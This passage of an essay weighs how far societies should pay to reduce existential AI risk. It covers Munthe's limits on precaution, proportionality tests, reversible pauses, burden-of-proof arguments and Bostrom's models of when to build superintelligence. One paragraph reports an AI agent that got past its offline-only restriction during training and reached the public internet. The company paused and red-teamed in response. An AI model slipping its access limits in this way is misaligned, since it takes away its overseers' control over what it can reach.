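The chance that a restriction might backfire counts against it, but doesn't limit spending that clearly helps. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) asks why a society that takes an existential risk seriously should ever stop paying to reduce it.

His question arises because a government can always do more research before deciding whether to allow a dangerous technology. Normally it stops when making a decision matters more than being slightly more certain. But if the possible harm is the end of humanity, nothing seems to matter more than being certain. Each existential risk would then take up all the time and money society has.

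Munthe's first solution is that once a "good enough" option exists, options that sacrifice more for precaution become much harder to justify. He imagines ten options for a new farming technology, numbered from 0 (use it at once) to 9 (never use it). The options in between involve increasing amounts of research into its ecological risks. If option 5 is good enough, options 1 to 4 are careless, and options 6 to 9 sacrifice too much for precaution.

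It is hard to say what counts as good enough. It can't simply mean the middle option, because the options may all be excellent or all be terrible. Munthe prefers an absolute standard, under which society need not give up clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to protect itself from a meteorite. But he has not worked out what the standard would be.

In the original table, a government might call the hedge good enough because it never scores below −600, even when restriction backfires. In the inflated table, which multiplies the losses by a million, the hedge can score −600 million and no policy meets the standard. A limit on acceptable losses therefore fails when losses are inflated, which is the case that caused the worry. A standard for how thoroughly a government has investigated the risk might avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide how thorough is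 enough.

His second solution is practical, and he considers it slightly more promising. People hesitate to start huge projects with no clear end, and once they start one, they find reasons to keep going. A government should therefore decide in advance when its precautions will end. The exit points can be somewhat arbitrary, because they only have to work reasonably well.

The weakness is that the argument for a precaution is just as strong when the precaution expires. Someone who accepted a two-year halt because of the size of *L* will want two more years unless something has changed. Exit points therefore have to bind a later government that may be as frightened as the present one.

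### Proportionality

Another limit on restrictions is the proportionality test, which courts use in Germany, Canada and elsewhere. A law that limits rights must serve a legitimate aim and help to achieve it. There must be no less restrictive measure that would work as well, and the law's benefits must justify its burden.

If *q* is above 50%, a halt does worse in a fast takeoff than resilience-first, so it does not help achieve the aim. If *q* is between 7.7% and 50%, a halt helps, but the hedge restricts much less and does better on average. A court that accepted these figures would strike down the halt because a less restrictive measure was available.

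If *q* is below 7.7%, the hedge is still milder than the halt but no longer works as well, so the court has to weigh the halt's benefits against its burdens. This brings back the original inequality, in which a large enough *L* justifies the halt. Munthe similarly objects that Steel's efficiency requirement does not say what level of precaution to choose.

The test is still useful, because it forces the government to compare a halt with audits and reserve powers instead of with doing nothing.

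### Reversible steps

Governments could also prefer reversible steps. OpenAI took such a step in September 2026, after an AI agent that was supposed to have only an offline copy of the web found a way onto the public internet during training. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses).

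OpenAI later resumed frontier training after tightening security and barring internet access during training runs, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

This is close to what Munthe recommends, but it was an easy case because OpenAI could check whether it had fixed a specific technical fault. A government that halted all frontier training would need to know whether AI in general was safe to develop, and no similar test exists for that. The pause also applied only to OpenAI. When OpenAI announced an earlier pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

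A short halt loses less in a slow takeoff than a long one, but it also protects people for less time. Compared with the hedge, a halt a tenth as long as the one in the table might lose 7 points instead of 70 in a slow takeoff. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin at any time, the shorter halt also gains only 5 points instead of 50, so the threshold for *p* is still 58%. Being able to reverse a halt therefore makes it more attractive only if the government can time it for when the danger is greatest or learn something during it that affects what to do next.

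Temporary measures can also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time a pause is due to end, people may decide to extend it. Even if the pause does end, some of its effects are irreversible, because people will have died while waiting for a cure.

### Freedom and the burden of proof

None of these limits stops *L* from winning in the end, but Narayanan and Kapoor propose one that might. They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle applies to licences for AI developers but not to public funding for defences, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. In their experience, many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill mainly because they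 thought the government was exceeding its authority and had given unconvincing reasons.

Pointing to a larger potential loss cannot overcome this objection. If someone reasonably rejects the forecast of a fast takeoff, they have no more reason to accept a halt when its supporters double their estimate of how bad extinction would be.

The obvious reply is that a government that does nothing also imposes a risk on people who reject that risk. A person who reasonably believes that frontier training could kill her has not agreed to take that chance and cannot opt out. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence suggests that many people may be in her position. In his lecture slides *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe says that ignoring a possible danger is also morally objectionable, because it is reckless or negligent. But he adds that halting a technology can expose people to other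 extreme risks that the technology would have reduced.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state is more responsible for its own coercion than for risks that private companies create, and many liberals would agree. But protecting people from each other is one of a state's main jobs, and the state often has to act before everyone accepts that a danger is real. If one reasonable objector could block any restriction, governments could hardly regulate new technologies.

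The principle works better as a reason to prefer some restrictions over others. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should favour policies acceptable to people with a wide range of values and try to avoid restrictions that people can reasonably reject. Reporting duties meet this standard more easily than a halt, because even people who expect a slow takeoff have reasons to want them.

Some developers have started to accept part of the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It describes a full safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation, as an aspiration because AI systems are harder to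 analyse. OpenAI would have little ground to object to a law that required this documentation, but a smaller rival that never agreed to the idea could still object.

### The cost of delay

The same reasoning can also require moving quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

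In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone keeps the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it increases life expectancy if the probability of disaster, *x*, satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so people should accept any risk below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it added a million, the limit would be above 99.99%. A large enough promise can therefore justify almost any risk of extinction, just as a large enough threat can justify almost any restriction.

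The 97% comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. A government is more likely to be choosing between now and later, and Bostrom also models that choice. The risk starts at *R* and falls at a rate *r* as safety research progresses. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*R*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

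or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it cuts it by 90% each year, less than two years is enough. If it cuts it by only 1% each year, the model recommends not waiting at all, because people would die faster than the risk fell.

In the model, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which is still high. Another year of research would then remove about two percentage points, too little to make up for the people who would die during that year.

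In Bostrom's models, people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should usually wait somewhat longer for superintelligence. People who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. If medical advances greatly extended life first, waiting for decades could make sense. Bostrom also expects safety research to be most productive once developers have a system to study, so in many of his models the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

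Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. It also counts only people who are alive now, and in a reply to readers on LessWrong he says he would not argue that this is the correct point of view. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. So the choice of whose lives to count can determine whether enormous stakes are a reason to hurry or to wait.

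The inflated table multiplied the losses in a fast takeoff by a million but left the benefits of AI in a slow takeoff unchanged. If those benefits include centuries of extra life for billions of people, someone could just as well multiply them by a million. The threshold at which the halt beats the hedge would then return to 58%.
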